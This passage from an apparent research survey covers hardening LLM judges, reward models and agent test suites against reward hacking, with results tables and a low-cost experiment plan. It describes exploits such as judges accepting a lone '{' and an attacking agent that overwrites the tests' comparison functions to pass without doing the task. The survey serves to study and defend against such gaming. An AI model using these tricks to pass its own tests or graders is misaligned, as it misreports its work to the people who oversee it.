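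The untrained 7B model accepted 12.6% of the test responses on average. A judge that another group had trained on the 160,000 graded answers alone accepted 1.1%, and the Master model accepted 0.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on ordinary graded answers. The Master model's extra examples mainly helped with the worst remaining cases, lowering the highest acceptance rate for any single response on any benchmark from 11.5% to 2.9%.

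Fine-tuning a judge can make it more accurate on normal answers but easier to exploit. After Huang and colleagues gave a verifier extra training, its accuracy on normal answers rose from 93.3% to 97.9% in measurements by Lyu and colleagues. The share of problems on which it accepted a lone "{" also rose, from 13% to 63%. A team that fine-tunes a judge should retest it on such tricks afterwards.

The Master models' near-zero rates apply to blank responses, punctuation and stock openings. Zhao and colleagues suggest also testing phrases from later in a solution, such as claims to have checked the work. There is little reason to expect the same training data to help against the fluent wrong solutions that fooled Wang's judges, because those contain real working and a definite answer.

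*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses hardened reward models to train generators with 3 and 8 billion parameters. These generators stayed closer to their starting point than generators trained with the ordinary reward model. Another language model also preferred their answers, though that model may miss the same flaws as the reward models.

A developer with access to a reward model's weights can also harden it without training. Such a model computes its score by multiplying an internal vector by a fixed set of weights, w. *HARVE* (2026) compares good answers with matched exploits to find the directions, u₁ to uₖ, in which the internal vectors differ. It then removes those directions from the weights:

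new w = w − (w · u₁)u₁ − … − (w · uₖ)uₖ

The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Moving along any of them no longer changes the score. The method would not affect an exploit that works through some other direction. It made eight reward models more robust than fine-tuning did and preserved their general performance. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit.

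### Repairing tests against stronger agents

For coding agents, hardening the judge means repairing the tests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* examines whether a weaker model can make tests safe to use with stronger agents. The procedure first moves the tests to a separate environment that the agent cannot edit. The weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then reads the test code and looks for a way to pass without doing the task. When it finds one, it repairs the tests and searches again.

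A repair must pass three checks: a reviewer finds no weakened or altered requirements, known legitimate solutions still pass, and a model that has not seen the tests can still solve the task.

The table shows how the stronger Claude Opus 5 did on 102 command-line tasks, as a share of attempts.

| State of the tests | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without the test code | Attacks that succeed with the test code |
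|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After up to 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Final tests, repaired without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Separation alone more than halved the success of attacks by an agent that couldn't read the tests, but it did little against an agent that could. An agent trained against the tests for a long time may come to resemble one that can read them, so the last column is the safer guide for training. Repair also had diminishing returns, since with the test code visible, the first two rounds cut attack success by 19 percentage points and the remaining rounds by 14.

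Repeated search and repair worked better than one large repair, which never reached the attacks that came later. After a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks, with the same checks, attacks with the test code still succeeded 83.3% of the time. In one task, the attacker disabled a comparison function that the tests imported from a software library. The repaired tests used their own function, the attacker overwrote that too, and the next repair built the comparison directly into the tests.

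In the last row, the judge was strict but skipped the checks. This blocked a few more attacks but raised the failure rate of honest attempts by 20 percentage points.

Hardening with weaker models also protected against GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose success with the test code fell by 33 and 43 points. The effect on an agent that trains against the repaired tests has not been measured. Better tests can't help if the developer has given the agent the answers, a case that *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) distinguishes from reward hacking.

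### The shelf life of a trained judge

A judge trained on answers from today's generators may do worse on answers from later ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this with older generators that solved about 25% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems and newer ones that solved about 45%. They trained some judges on the older generators' answers and others on the newer ones', using about 70,000 examples each time.

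In every test, the judge saw one correct and one wrong answer from the same generator. It scored a point only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. The table gives the scores on new questions for judges trained both on good verdicts and on comparisons of good and bad verdicts.

| Base model of the judge | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
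|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Judges trained on older answers scored 3 to 6 points lower on newer ones. Outdated training data explains at most part of this drop, since the base models also scored 3 to 5 points lower on the newer answers without any training. Comparing judges on the same newer answers removes this difference between the answer sets. On those answers, training on newer answers instead of older ones raised the score by 4.0, 7.6 and 5.9 points for the three models. On the older answers, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 2.1.

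On newer answers, the older judges still achieved 76% to 87% of the improvement over the base model that up-to-date training achieved. These percentages are a new calculation from the published scores. A team with little money could reasonably postpone retraining if it can tolerate losing 13% to 24% of that improvement.

Updating an old judge can take fewer training steps than training a new one. With a method that used only the comparisons, the older Llama judge scored 33.9% on newer answers. About 1,000 further training steps raised this to 37.2%, while 2,800 steps from scratch on newer answers reached 40.9%.

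Retraining data should include new questions as well as answers from newer generators. The judges trained on newer answers scored 6 to 10 points lower on questions they had not seen in training than on fresh answers to familiar questions. For two of the three models, this drop was larger than the gain from updating the generators.

Nobody had optimized the newer generators against these judges, so the study measures how the judges age on ordinary mistakes. A judge could become outdated much sooner if a generator were optimized against it.

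### A minimal experiment

A small team can test a proposed repair without training anything. Gozel's whole experiment, in which models wrote and judged over 1,600 programs, cost about £27.

The team needs to test its current generator, and a stronger one that may replace it, with both the current judge and the repaired judge, which gives four cells. About 100 problems with gold labels are enough for a first look. Each generator writes 16 answers per problem, and both judges score all 3,200 answers, which takes 6,400 judge calls. In each cell, the team compares a random answer to each problem with the one the judge scores highest. This best-of-N selection shows whether the repair still works under some optimization.

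The control picks from the same 16 answers by gold label. If this barely improves accuracy over a random pick, the generator rarely produces correct answers, so a better judge would have few to select.

Three fresh sets of answers are a sensible minimum. In Zhou's similar experiment with 120 programming problems, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.67. An experiment of this size can detect whether the gap has halved, but not a difference of a few points.

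Before starting on mitigation, the team should read some of the accepted answers that the gold label marks as wrong, to catch labelling errors. If the repair is a commit-first procedure, the team should also test whether each judge can solve the problems itself. Gozel did this with 12 calls per judge, which cost 3 pence for the smaller judge and 15 pence for the larger one. Neither judge ever solved the task on which commit-first judging backfired.

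The team should set its break-even point before looking at the results. With the prices in the invented example, the break-even point is a 17% cut in wrongly accepted answers.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The cut exceeds break-even for both generators, even after selection | Buy the repair |
| The cut is large for random answers but falls below break-even after selection | Try another judging procedure, or spend the money on the generator |
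| The cut holds only for the current generator | Buy the repair, and budget for retraining the judge when the generator changes |
| Picking by gold label hardly improves accuracy | Improve the generator first |

If the judge will supply a training reward, the team should also train the current generator separately with the old judge, the repaired judge and the gold label. A reasonable start would be three runs each with the old judge and the gold label, and four with the repaired judge because repairs can be less predictable than the original failure. On the task where commit-first judging backfired, Gozel's two runs with it ended with average hidden-test scores of 96% and 67%, whereas both runs with ordinary judging recovered fully. Small training runs by Lyu and colleagues took 2 to 7 hours each on one GPU, so ten would take 20 to 70 GPU-hours.

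Selection alone cannot show that a judge is safe to use in long training, because the answers may not include rare tricks. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untrained generator used any of the 14 known tricks, so a set of 3,200 responses would probably contain none. The team can submit those tricks to the judge by hand. Testing all 14 on 100 problems takes 1,400 calls per judge.
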